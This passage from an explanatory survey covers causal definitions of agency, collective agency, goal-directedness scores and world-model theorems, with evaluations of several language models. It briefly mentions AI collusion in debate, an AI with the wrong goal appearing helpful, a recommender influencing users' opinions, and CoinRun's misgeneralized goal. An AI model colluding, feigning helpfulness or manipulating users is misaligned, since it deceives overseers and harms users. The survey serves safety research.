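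An actor-critic system as a whole can pursue a reward even though neither the actor nor the critic has the reward as its utility. Suppose that a robot gets a reward 30% of the time if it turns left and 80% of the time if it turns right. The critic learns the scores 0.3 and 0.8, and the actor turns right. If someone swapped the two probabilities and trained the system again, the actor would turn left.

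*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to check the labels by experiment. It defines an agent as, roughly, a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximize its profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. In its announcement, *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (2022), DeepMind said the work offers "an extra layer of assurance" that a diagram contains no modeling mistake.

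### Causal games and mechanism variables

The definition needs a model in which policies can change in response to other things. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) introduced such a model, the causal game, which is a diagram for several agents. The definition of deception also uses causal games. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch had introduced similar diagrams in 2003 as an efficient way to solve games, but the arrows between chance nodes in their diagrams didn't have to be causal.

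One of their examples is a job market in which a worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system has data on the worker's education but not their temperament. The worker gains 5 from getting a job, and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working or 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 if it hires a hard-working worker, loses 2 if it hires a lazy one, and loses 1 if it rejects a hard-working one.

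Suppose half of all workers are hard-working, everyone goes to university, and the firm hires only graduates. Nobody can do better by changing strategy alone, and the firm gains 0.5 per applicant on average. If the share of hard workers then falls to one in five and the hiring system keeps its old rule, the firm loses 1 per applicant. If the firm learns of the change first, it can reject everyone and lose only 0.2, and workers then have no reason to study.

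Hammond and colleagues call a change post-policy if it comes after the agents have settled on their policies, and pre-policy if the agents can still adapt. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the distinction to changes that only some of the agents can see. A game can also have several equilibria. If half of workers are hard-working, for example, it is also an equilibrium for the firm to hire everyone and for nobody to study. So one often has to ask whether a change would have a given effect in every equilibrium.

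To show which agents can adapt to which changes, Hammond and colleagues use a mechanized graph, which gives each ordinary node an extra parent called its mechanism variable. This variable represents the rule that governs the node. For a decision, it is the agent's rule for making that decision, and for any other node, it is the probabilities that link the node to its other parents. A pre-policy change is an intervention on a mechanism variable, and a post-policy change is an intervention on an ordinary node.

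Mechanism variables can also affect one another. In the job market, the hiring rule depends on the share of hard workers and on the workers' rule for choosing university, which depends in turn on the hiring rule. Loops like this are allowed among mechanism variables but not among ordinary nodes.

Research on causation usually assumes that mechanisms are independent. Countries differ in altitude, for example, but altitude affects temperature the same way in each. Agents violate this assumption because they choose their rules based on how the rest of the system works. Kenton and colleagues used this exception to test for agents.

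### A mouse on ice

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and slips to the opposite side with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left square otherwise.

If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it goes left, the probability is 0.30. The best choice depends on both the ice and the cheese:

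| Chance of ending up on the intended side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of getting cheese by going right | Chance of getting cheese by going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The mouse reverses its choice if the cheese is moved, or if the ice is made so slippery that the mouse usually lands on the wrong side. The mouse has to know about the change, which it could learn over many trials. If an experimenter moves the cheese for a single trial after the mouse has learned where the cheese usually is, the mouse will still go right.

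The mechanized graph therefore has arrows from two other mechanisms, the iciness and the cheese distribution, to the mouse's decision rule. These arrows run from the consequences of the choice back to the choice. Kenton and colleagues note that this fits Scott Garrabrant's description of agents as ways for the future to influence the past, through the agent's model of the future.

The mouse responds to the ice only because its position determines whether it gets the cheese. To separate means from ends, Kenton and colleagues label some arrows between mechanisms as terminal. An arrow from the mechanism of $W$ to the mechanism of $V$ is terminal if it meets two conditions:

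- the mechanism of $V$ still responds when $W$ no longer affects anything downstream;
- the mechanism of $V$ stops responding when $V$ no longer affects anything downstream.

Suppose an experimenter gives the mouse cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then no longer has any reason to care about the ice, so the arrow from the iciness isn't terminal. The arrow from the cheese distribution passes the first condition automatically, because getting the cheese has no further effects in the model. It also passes the second, because if the mouse lands in a random square whichever way it tries to go, it has no reason to respond to where the cheese is.

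Three algorithms build on this:

1. The first draws the mechanized graph. For each pair of variables, it holds everything else fixed, changes one and checks whether the other responds. It then tests which arrows between mechanisms are terminal.
2. The second turns the mechanized graph into a causal game. A node is a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and a utility if one leads out. Terminal arrows also link the decisions and utilities that belong to the same agent. All remaining nodes are chance nodes.
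3. The third goes in the opposite direction, from a causal game to the mechanized graph it implies.

In the mouse example, the only terminal arrow runs from the cheese distribution to the decision rule. The second algorithm therefore labels the mouse's choice a decision, getting the cheese a utility, and the mouse's position a chance node.

### When the algorithms are right

Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms together recover the correct causal game under five assumptions:

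1. Directed paths connect all of an agent's decisions and utilities into one cluster, and no two agents share a cluster.
2. Agents know about every change to the mechanisms and respond with the best policy in every situation.
3. Agents always break ties between equally good policies in the same order, so they never switch without a reason.
4. Terminal arrows lead only into the mechanisms of decisions.
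5. The experimenter can make any node depend on its parents in any deterministic way.

They regard the first assumption as the most restrictive and show two ways it can fail. In an assistance game, a robot helps a human without being told what the human wants, and both have the same utility. The algorithm assigns all the decisions to a single agent because it can't distinguish agents that share a utility.

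The assumption also fails when an agent's utility isn't downstream of its own decision. Suppose a manager must divide a fixed bonus budget among employees. The bonuses affect only the employees' pay, and the employees' effort affects only the manager's profits. A sensible manager would choose a bonus rule that encourages effort. But under the second assumption, each agent takes the other agents' rules as given, so the manager has no reason to prefer one bonus rule to another. The algorithm then labels the bonuses as chance variables.

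The second and fifth assumptions also look hard for real machine-learning systems to meet. Training rarely finds the best policy, and retraining a large model for every possible change to its environment would be far too expensive. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the experiments can also be thought experiments, and they treat their own examples that way.

### Two diagrams corrected

Applying the method to actor-critic shows that the single-agent diagram was wrong to draw the actor as a chance node. If the effect of actions on the state changes and everything else stays fixed, the critic changes its scores. The actor doesn't respond to this change if the critic's scores are held fixed, but it does respond to changes in the scores. Terminal arrows run from the mechanism of $Y$ to the actor's rule and from the mechanism of the critic's utility to the critic's rule. The system therefore contains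 two agents with different goals.

This explains why the answer was wrong but does not give the correct one. The criterion for an instrumental control incentive applies to only one agent, and Kenton and colleagues had no version for the combined influence of an actor and a critic. They observed that a coarser diagram, in which one agent chooses the action and receives the reward, gives the expected incentive, but they did not explain what justifies using it.

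Kenton and colleagues' second example, the redesigned recommender from *Agent Incentives*, is more troubling for the safety program. The recommender seemed to have no incentive to influence users' opinions because it is rewarded for the clicks that a model predicts from their original opinions. But developers would normally train that model on past clicks. If users began to react differently to the posts, the click data would change, which would change the model's predictions and then the recommender's choice of posts. The recommender would be adapting to how its posts influence people, which they treat as a sign of goal-directed influence.

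The incentive disappears if the predictions come from a procedure that doesn't depend on how posts change opinions, as with the path-specific objectives that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt later proposed. But the causal influence diagram is the same whether or not the procedure depends on this. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a graphical incentive analysis is reliable only if no mechanism except an agent's decision rule depends on another mechanism. Everitt co-wrote both papers, so this correction comes from within the group.

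The condition is reasonable for a hand-written reward function, but a reward model trained on human reactions is more likely to violate it. The result also makes more precise Armstrong and Gorman's earlier worry about the same recommender, that a model learned from ordinary data may bring back the influence the designer meant to remove.

### Rocks, thermostats and frozen policies

A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe. It is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

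A thermostat is harder to classify. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, so by the 2022 definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. A thermostat passes more easily under the behavioral test of intention that Ward and colleagues proposed, because turning off the heating when the room will be warm anyway counts as evidence of intention. Kenton and colleagues require the rule itself to change, not just the action it produces.

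"Discovering Agents" treats the training process as the agent in most reinforcement learning systems. Once training ends, the policy is frozen and would not adapt if its actions began to have different effects. The training process would have produced a different policy if the actions had had those effects during training. The paper presents this as an insight, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

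This is also a limitation for safety, because researchers who worry that a trained system may competently pursue the wrong goal need to know about the policy itself. For example, the CoinRun agent ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. Its training process adapts to where the coin is, so the method would identify the coin as the goal. The method would not count the frozen policy, which pursues something else, as an agent.

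Language models are a further complication because, as MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out in *Agency from a causal perspective*, they can learn some things from a prompt, without retraining. For example, a model that reads that two buttons have swapped functions may switch to pressing the other button. Whether this is a change of policy depends on how the modeler draws the prompt. If the modeler draws it as an observation, the model is following the same fixed policy in a new situation. If the modeler draws it as the means by which the model learns about a changed mechanism, the model has adapted and is an agent in its own right.

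MacDermott and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree, so they don't need to draw a sharp line. They borrow a scale from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which Darwinian agents adapt by evolution, Skinnerian agents by experience, Popperian agents by planning and Gregorian agents by learning from others. A species that grows thicker fur over many generations is at the bottom, and a person who puts on a coat is much higher. MacDermott and colleagues place language models in the highest group.

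### Comparison with other definitions

Dennett also supplied the idea behind the 2022 definition. He argued that we take the intentional stance toward a system when we predict its behavior from beliefs and goals, as we do with animals, and the physical stance when we predict it from its mechanism, as we do with planets. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) says that someone who takes this view seriously may conclude that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. Kenton and colleagues present their definition as either an elaboration of the intentional stance or an alternative to it.

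*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) had already formalized Dennett's two stances in another way. It describes a system either as a device, by listing the output it gives for each input, or as an agent, by stating the function it optimizes. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each description given the system's behavior. The paper illustrates the method with an object moving in a small grid world. The idea is that an agent's behavior should be much shorter to describe by its goal than move by move.

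Kenton and colleagues raise two objections. First, if a system makes only one choice between two options, the description of its behavior is already so short that stating a goal doesn't shorten it. The mouse would therefore be hard to classify, although it is easy to test how it responds when the cheese is moved. Second, if we consider only what a system actually does, the rock may count as an agent, because we can't distinguish optimal behavior from behavior that is optimal by accident.

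Both objections seem right, but compression has the practical advantage of needing only observations. The 2022 method needs experiments on every mechanism, including the ones that determine what the suspected agent wants. Someone watching an unfamiliar system from outside could apply the method of Orseau and colleagues but might have no way to run those experiments.

### The choice of variables

The algorithms can label the same node a decision or a utility, depending on which other variables the modeler includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. The blueprint determines which thermometer gets built, and the thermometer determines whether the readings are correct. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is the decision and the correctness of the readings is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeler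 leaves out the blueprint, or the utility if the modeler leaves out the correctness of the readings instead.

All three descriptions are reasonable, because a person did make a decision with a purpose. But the labels identify only the last thing in the model that the agent cares about, not the agent's final goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that whether a system has agency depends on the observer's prior commitments. It starts from a definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal and adapts its outputs to that goal.

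Ryan Carey, who helped develop the framework but did not work on the 2022 paper, objected that the method takes the hardest step as given. Commenting on the lead author's summary of the paper on the AI Alignment Forum (zac_kenton, 2022), he wrote that the definition works well once someone has divided a system into ordinary variables and mechanisms. A physical system doesn't come divided in this way, so one must first decide what counts as a policy and which influences on it count as representing the effects of the agent's actions.

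Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. He thought the definition did more to "crystallise how hard it is to identify agents" than to show how to identify them in practice.

Tom Everitt replied that if a situation repeats, the division follows from the ordinary variables alone. The paper's appendix shows this for an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several slot machines and sees the payout. The algorithm's rule for picking in the second round depends on its first pick and payout. If the modeler leaves out the events of the first round, an arrow runs directly from the rule that governs payouts to the rule for picking. Treating each rule as the same variable in both rounds then gives a mechanized graph, in which the pick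 is a decision and the payout is its utility.

Everitt answered that the reflex and the ant both result from adaptation by evolution, just as the thermostat results from its designers' choices. He wanted to develop a separate idea of "proper agents", which can adapt by themselves, as people can without further evolution.

The slot-machine construction answers Carey for systems that learn from repeated trials, including most systems in training. It helps less with the reflex and the ant, where the repetitions take place over generations and the adapting system is evolution. It also does not determine which ordinary variables to include.

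When another reader asked how much computation the method would need, zac_kenton guessed that it would grow with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs to test grows at that rate, but the algorithm as written may have to test each pair under every combination of values of the other variables. Everitt thought the value of the work lay in clarifying concepts, and wrote that "whether there are practical causal inference algorithms or not is almost irrelevant".

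This is a weaker claim than the one in DeepMind's announcement, and the evidence supports it better. The definition explained a mistake in the actor-critic diagram and an ambiguity in the recommender diagram. Researchers found both problems by thinking carefully about systems they already understood.

### Several agents as one

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) gave the first justification for the coarser actor-critic diagram in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, by working out when a group of agents counts as a single agent. They are concerned that simple AI systems might together form an agent with abilities and goals that none of them has alone. On their behavioral view, a group is an agent if treating it as rational and goal-directed correctly predicts what it does. The group doesn't need a leader or a common goal, so a market of buyers and sellers could qualify.

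Their main tool is causal abstraction, which specifies when a simple causal model is faithful to a more detailed one. It requires two translations. One, $\tau$, turns values of the detailed variables, $V$, into values of the simple ones, $V^*$. The other, $\omega$, turns changes to the detailed mechanisms into changes to the simple ones. The simple model, $\mathcal{M}^*$, is an abstraction of the detailed model, $\mathcal{M}$, if for every change $y$ that $\omega$ can translate,

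$$P_{\mathcal{M};\,y}(\tau(V)) = P_{\mathcal{M}^*;\,\omega(y)}(V^*).$$

Making a change in the detailed model and then translating the result must give the same probabilities as translating the change first and then making it in the simple model. If there are several equilibria, both models must have the same set of possible results.

For actor-critic, the simple model keeps only the action, the state and the reward, with an agent that chooses the action to maximize the reward. It leaves out the critic and both original utilities. In the robot example, the critic in the detailed model learns that turning right has an expected reward of 0.8, and the actor turns right. The agent in the simple model compares the expected rewards of 0.3 and 0.8 directly and also turns right. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models agree under any change to how actions affect the state or how the state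 affects the reward.

The simple model is therefore a valid abstraction, and its agent has the reward as its utility. A path runs from the action through the state to the reward, so under the single-agent criterion the agent now has the control incentive that Christiano expected. The proof assumes that the critic always predicts the expected reward exactly. If a real critic makes systematic mistakes, the actor will follow the critic's scores, and the pair will not behave like an agent that maximizes the reward.

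Two agents with the same goal do not always form a single agent. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives a utility of 2 if both choose 1, a utility of 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. A single agent controlling both choices would choose 1 twice. Two separate agents could both keep choosing 0, because neither can gain by switching alone. The pair is therefore a collective agent if each member chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt, but not if each simply responds to what the other does. The 2022 algorithm would assign both choices to one agent in either case, because it relies only on the shared utility.

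### Agency that predicts nothing

Under the 2026 definition, a variable is an agent with a given utility function if its mechanism responds rationally to that utility in every situation. This makes everything an agent, even the rock, because any behavior is rational for an agent that is indifferent to all outcomes. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behavior differs between at least two situations, which excludes the rock.

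Taken literally, this definition still includes too much. A click-prediction model changes whenever someone retrains it on new data. All these changes count as rational under a constant utility function, so the model qualifies as a non-trivial agent even though it has no preference between outcomes. Kenton and colleagues avoid this with their second condition for terminal arrows, since the model would change in the same way even if nobody used its predictions.

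Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a theorem that rules out collective agency in some cases. If the mechanisms of all the parts that make up a node in the simple model are fixed, so that they respond to nothing, then the node can't be a non-trivial agent. The theorem assumes that the simple model keeps all the information about what influences that node, and that each change in the simple model corresponds to some change in the detailed one. For example, describing a pile of rocks as a wall doesn't make it an agent.

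They suggest that such results could one day help with debate, a safety proposal in which two AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Debate fails if the systems collude, which would make them in effect one agent with its own goal. However, this theorem applies only to parts that do not adapt, and debating systems do adapt. It therefore gives no assurance in the difficult cases, where the members of a group are already agents.

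### Countries as agents

People often speak of what a country wants. To see when this is accurate, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, whose votes determine how much each country pollutes. If country $c$ pollutes by $q_c$ and the world total is $Q_W$, citizen $i$ of that country has the utility

$$a_{ci}q_c - b_{ci}q_c^2 - d_{ci}Q_W^2.$$

Citizens therefore benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point, but are harmed by pollution from every country. The researchers then lowered the benefit $a_{ci}$ by different amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and computed the new equilibrium among all citizens.

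The simple model has only five agents, the countries, with utilities of the same form and parameters $A_c$, $B_c$ and $D_c$. Setting the derivative of a country's utility to zero gives its pollution in equilibrium:

$$q_c = \frac{A_c}{2B_c} - \frac{D_c}{B_c}Q_W.$$

Only the ratios $A_c/B_c$ and $D_c/B_c$ matter. The researchers estimated $D_c/B_c$ by watching how each country responded when only other countries' citizens changed. They trained a neural network, which is the translation $\omega$, on 1,000 examples to predict $A_c/B_c$ from the changes to individual citizens. If the countries behave like agents, the five-agent model should then predict how much they pollute.

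They tried three voting systems on 500 new sets of changes. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country chooses the level that maximizes their total utility. Under median voting, the median vote wins. Under random dictatorship, one citizen drawn at random decides for the country. The baseline always predicts the level of pollution before any changes. The errors are average absolute errors, added up over the five countries:

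| Voting system | Error of the five-agent model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictatorship | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The result for median voting is the most informative, because treating the countries as agents predicts their behavior well even though nothing guarantees that their utilities have the assumed form. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, the citizens' utilities add up to a country utility of exactly that form, so the countries are agents by construction and the small remaining error comes from the network.

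The failure under random dictatorship is harder to interpret. In any one draw, each country acts rationally on its dictator's wishes. But the country's goal changes with each draw, and the network has no information about who was drawn. The large error may therefore show that the countries lack a stable goal, rather than that they lack agency at any given moment.

The simulation is deliberately simple, and the researchers chose the same kind of utility function for citizens and countries. The theory also describes agents that have already reached an equilibrium. Groups of AI systems that learn at the same time may never reach one, because each keeps changing its strategy in response to the others, and their strategies can cycle.

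## How goal-directed a system is and what it must know

The test in *Discovering Agents* classifies a system as either an agent or not, which is coarse for a mouse that usually goes to its cheese but sometimes wanders off. Two other lines of research also draw conclusions about a single system from its behavior. One measures how strongly the system pursues a goal, and the other proves what a system must have learned about its environment if it succeeds often enough. Both come largely from the group that developed causal influence diagrams, though the later papers in each line no longer use the diagrams.

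### Goal-directedness by degree

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG builds on Dennett's intentional stance and measures how well a goal predicts what the system does. It compares a prediction that assumes the system pursues a particular utility function with one that gives every option the same probability.

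A utility function by itself predicts only what a perfect agent would do. To cover imperfect agents, MacDermott et al. consider every level of expected utility that some policy can reach. For each level, they take the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible in all other respects, so the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the degree of success. The score uses whichever of these policies, $\pi'$, best predicts the actual policy, $\pi$. For one decision $D$ with $k$ options and observations $O$, it is

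$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi'(D \mid O) - \log \frac{1}{k}\right].$$

If there are several decisions, their terms add up.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 otherwise. The maximum-entropy policies choose each option with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is the option's expected utility and $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. With $\beta = \log 2$, going toward the cheese has a weight of 2 and going away has a weight of 1/2, so the policy goes toward the cheese exactly 80% of the time. The average log probability of this prediction is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. For an even guess it is log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores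 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

The score measures the strength of evidence. Over 20 trials, the 80% mouse's behavior would typically favor the cheese hypothesis over pure chance by nearly 50 to 1. A mouse that goes away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because avoidance that consistent is just as unlikely to happen by chance.

Rescaling the utility function does not change a system's MEG score, and the score is always 0 for something the system cannot influence. The score is also 0 for a constant utility function, because every policy then does equally well and the most random one is the same as the uniform guess used as the baseline. The constant utility functions that let Jørgensen and colleagues call anything an agent therefore do not make a system count as goal-directed under MEG.

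Often nobody knows which goal to test. One can then search a whole class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a grid of 40 squares, where an agent must reach a goal region without falling off a cliff. They made the goal region larger in steps and scored an optimal agent each time:

| Size of the goal region | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility function found |
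|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A goal that covers more squares is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence of a purpose. The score in the last column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and the search finds a narrower utility function that rewards only those. With a single goal square, the utility function found by the search scored lower than the true reward, so the search probably missed the best one, and the method guarantees only a lower bound on the score.

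They also prove a result about instrumental goals. If a set of variables d-separates an agent's decisions from its target, the agent scores at least as high on goal-directedness toward those variables as toward the target. For example, if an agent can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its behavior must look at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow's state as toward next week's, so an observer can find evidence of the goal without waiting a week.

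MEG needs no mechanism variables, which MacDermott and colleagues count as an advantage over the 2022 method. That method finds an agent in the mouse's graph only if the modeler has drawn the mechanisms as separate nodes, although the graph without them describes the same system. But MEG covers only the circumstances in which the system was observed. The CoinRun agent that learned to run to the end of the level would score as highly for collecting coins as for reaching the end, as long as the coins were always at the end. To tell the two goals apart, someone has to move the coin, as the 2022 method would require.

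The score also depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any policy that never randomizes gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes would be pointless. If a system pursues something that nobody thought to measure, its score may be misleadingly low. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticizes the definition on conceptual and technical grounds, and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. MacDermott and colleagues concede part of this, since they describe MEG as the evidence that a given set of variables provides. But two observers who agree on the variables and the class of utility functions should get the same number, which is objective enough for many purposes.

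### Whether language models do their best

A mouse with a poor sense of smell might go to the cheese 80% of the time while trying as hard as it can. A mouse with a perfect nose might do the same because it is not very hungry. MEG gives both a score of 0.19. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate motivation from ability. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a system uses the capabilities it has:

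$$GD = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}.$$

Here $R$ is the return on a task, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is the return the system would get if it fully used its capabilities. The formula does not use a causal graph.

The tasks use blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. A model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. There are four tasks:

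- **Information gathering.** The model measures the blocks and builds the tallest possible tower from two of them.
- **Cognitive effort.** The model knows the heights and divides all the blocks into two towers, making the lower one as high as possible.
- **Plan and execute.** The model must also build these towers. Each action has a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and each status update has a 20% chance of including a distracting passage from Wikipedia.
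- **Combined.** The model does all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

To estimate $R_{\text{full}}$, the researchers first test each part of a task separately. For information gathering, they ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors. They then simulate an agent that makes errors of this size and always picks the two blocks it thinks are tallest. Suppose that, with four blocks, two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average and the best two make one of 17 cm. If the model's measuring errors would lower the average height by 0.2 cm from this best result, full use of its abilities would give 16.8 cm. If its towers average only 16.2 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

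Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on the two tasks that required measuring, the researchers could not be certain that these two fell short. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor pair of towers.

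The ranking of models was similar across the four tasks and roughly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling. The ranking did not simply follow ability. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified tower but did no better than other models when it also had to plan, so it got a lower score. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

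These models are now old, so the method will matter longer than the ranking. The method assumes that models do their best on the small tasks used to measure ability. A model that took one careless measurement in both settings would seem to have low ability and full goal-directedness. The tests also cover only the goal in the prompt. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing brevity instead. A low score therefore doesn't rule out that a model is pursuing other goals.

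*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds evidence from models' internal representations. It argues that good behavior becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems become more capable, because appearing helpful may be useful to a system with the wrong goal.

### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Researchers have long disagreed about whether intelligent behavior requires a model of the world. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The theorem is much weaker than its title, since a regulator that always does the same thing could count as a "model". Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that a robot can manage by reacting to it.

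Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent must have learned a causal model if it can adapt to enough changes in its environment. The changes are local interventions, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value alone. For example, they might fix the value, shift it or reverse it. A mixture of interventions applies each one with a set probability. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

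- The decision doesn't affect any variable that goes on to affect the utility. This is true of most classifiers, but not of a robot that moves things around.
- The best policy depends on how the environment behaves.
- The researcher knows the utility function and which variables make up the environment. These include all common causes, though the agent may observe only some of them.
- The agent knows which intervention has taken place, and responds with an optimal policy without further training.

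Given these assumptions, the agent's policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable upstream of the utility. This holds for almost all choices of probabilities and utilities. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how much the utility varies but not its average.

The proof treats the agent as a policy oracle, which a researcher can ask what it would do under any intervention. Suppose a robot guesses whether a lawn is wet, and earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It sees nothing, but a researcher tells it about each intervention. She can recover the robot's causal model as follows:

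1. She turns the sprinkler on, and the robot guesses "wet". The chance of wet grass must be above one half, but she does not yet know how far above.
2. She announces a mixture. With probability $q$ she will turn the sprinkler on, and otherwise she will dry the grass. As she lowers $q$, the robot switches to "dry" at 0.625. At that point the two guesses are equally good, so the grass is wet half the time. The sprinkler must therefore leave it wet with probability 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.
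3. She turns the sprinkler off, and the robot guesses "dry". This time she mixes in a chance of wetting the grass herself. The robot switches when $q$ falls to 0.714, so the grass is dry with probability 0.5/0.714 = 0.7 and wet with probability 0.3.
4. Since 0.8 and 0.3 differ, the sprinkler affects the grass. Causal graphs have no loops, so the grass does not affect the sprinkler.
5. She leaves the sprinkler alone and mixes in a chance of drying the grass. The robot switches at 0.833, so the grass is normally wet with probability 0.6. This fits only if the sprinkler is on 60% of the time, because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6.

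The robot's guesses about the grass were enough on their own to work out how often the sprinkler runs. The general proof works the same way. It starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and moves backward along the arrows, holding the other variables fixed to find each variable's parents.

A nearly optimal agent reveals only an approximate model. The model's error grows in proportion to the agent's regret, which is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy. If the robot may lose up to 0.05 per guess, it could switch anywhere between $q$ = 0.59 and 0.66, and the researcher would put the sprinkler's effect between 0.76 and 0.84. She might also miss weak causal links.

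Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can find good policies under any soft intervention and for any other utility function over the same variables. This might explain how training on a narrow objective can lead to broad competence, although training can't produce a causal model if the data don't contain enough information to determine it.

A causal influence diagram sets up the problem, and the assumption about the decision is a condition on its arrows. Here, the researcher uses the agent's behavior to infer the part of the diagram that describes the environment. The safety program works in the opposite direction, from the diagram to the agent's behavior.

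### From many goals to a world model

The 2024 theorem varies the environment for a fixed goal, whereas *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the goal in a fixed environment. The 2025 paper does not need an influence diagram. It models the environment as a controlled Markov process, which consists of states, actions and the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Unlike in the 2024 theorem, the agent's actions may affect the environment. The process has finitely many states and its transition probabilities never change. The agent observes its current state and can get from any state to any other.

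A goal is a sequence of things to achieve, such as reaching a state or taking an action there, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. Suppose that for every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Then its policy determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability, with

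$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\left(1-P_{ss'}(a)\right)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof again uses the point at which the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose a door opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it. The researcher gives the robot a goal that it can meet in two ways, by correctly betting that ten pushes will open the door at most $r$ times or by correctly betting that they will open it more than $r$ times. The robot must commit to one bet before it starts pushing. The chance of more than six openings is 65%, and the chance of more than seven is 38%, so an optimal robot switches bets when $r$ goes from 6 to 7. From this switch, the researcher can estimate that each push has a chance of about 70% of opening the door. More pushes would give a more precise estimate.

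By the formula, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ and a maximum depth of 101 must know this probability to within 0.07. An agent with $\delta = 0.9$, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent, must also know it to within 0.07 if its maximum depth is 1,001. Even a poor agent therefore needs an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If the door opened once in 1,000 pushes, the first agent's error could be almost five times the true probability. Such an agent could meet the bound while knowing little about rare accidents, which may matter most to a safety engineer.

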